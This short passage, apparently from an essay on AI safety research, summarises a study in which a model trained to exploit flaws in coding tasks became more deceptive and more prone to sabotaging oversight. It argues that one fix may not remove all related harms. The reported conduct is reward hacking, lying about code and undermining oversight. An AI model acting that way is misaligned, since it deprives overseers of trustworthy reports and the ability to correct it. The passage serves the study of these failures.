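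Even when related harms share a cause, one fix may not remove them all. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A test for malicious answers could have missed this change, and suppressing a toxic persona might not stop the model from lying about its code.
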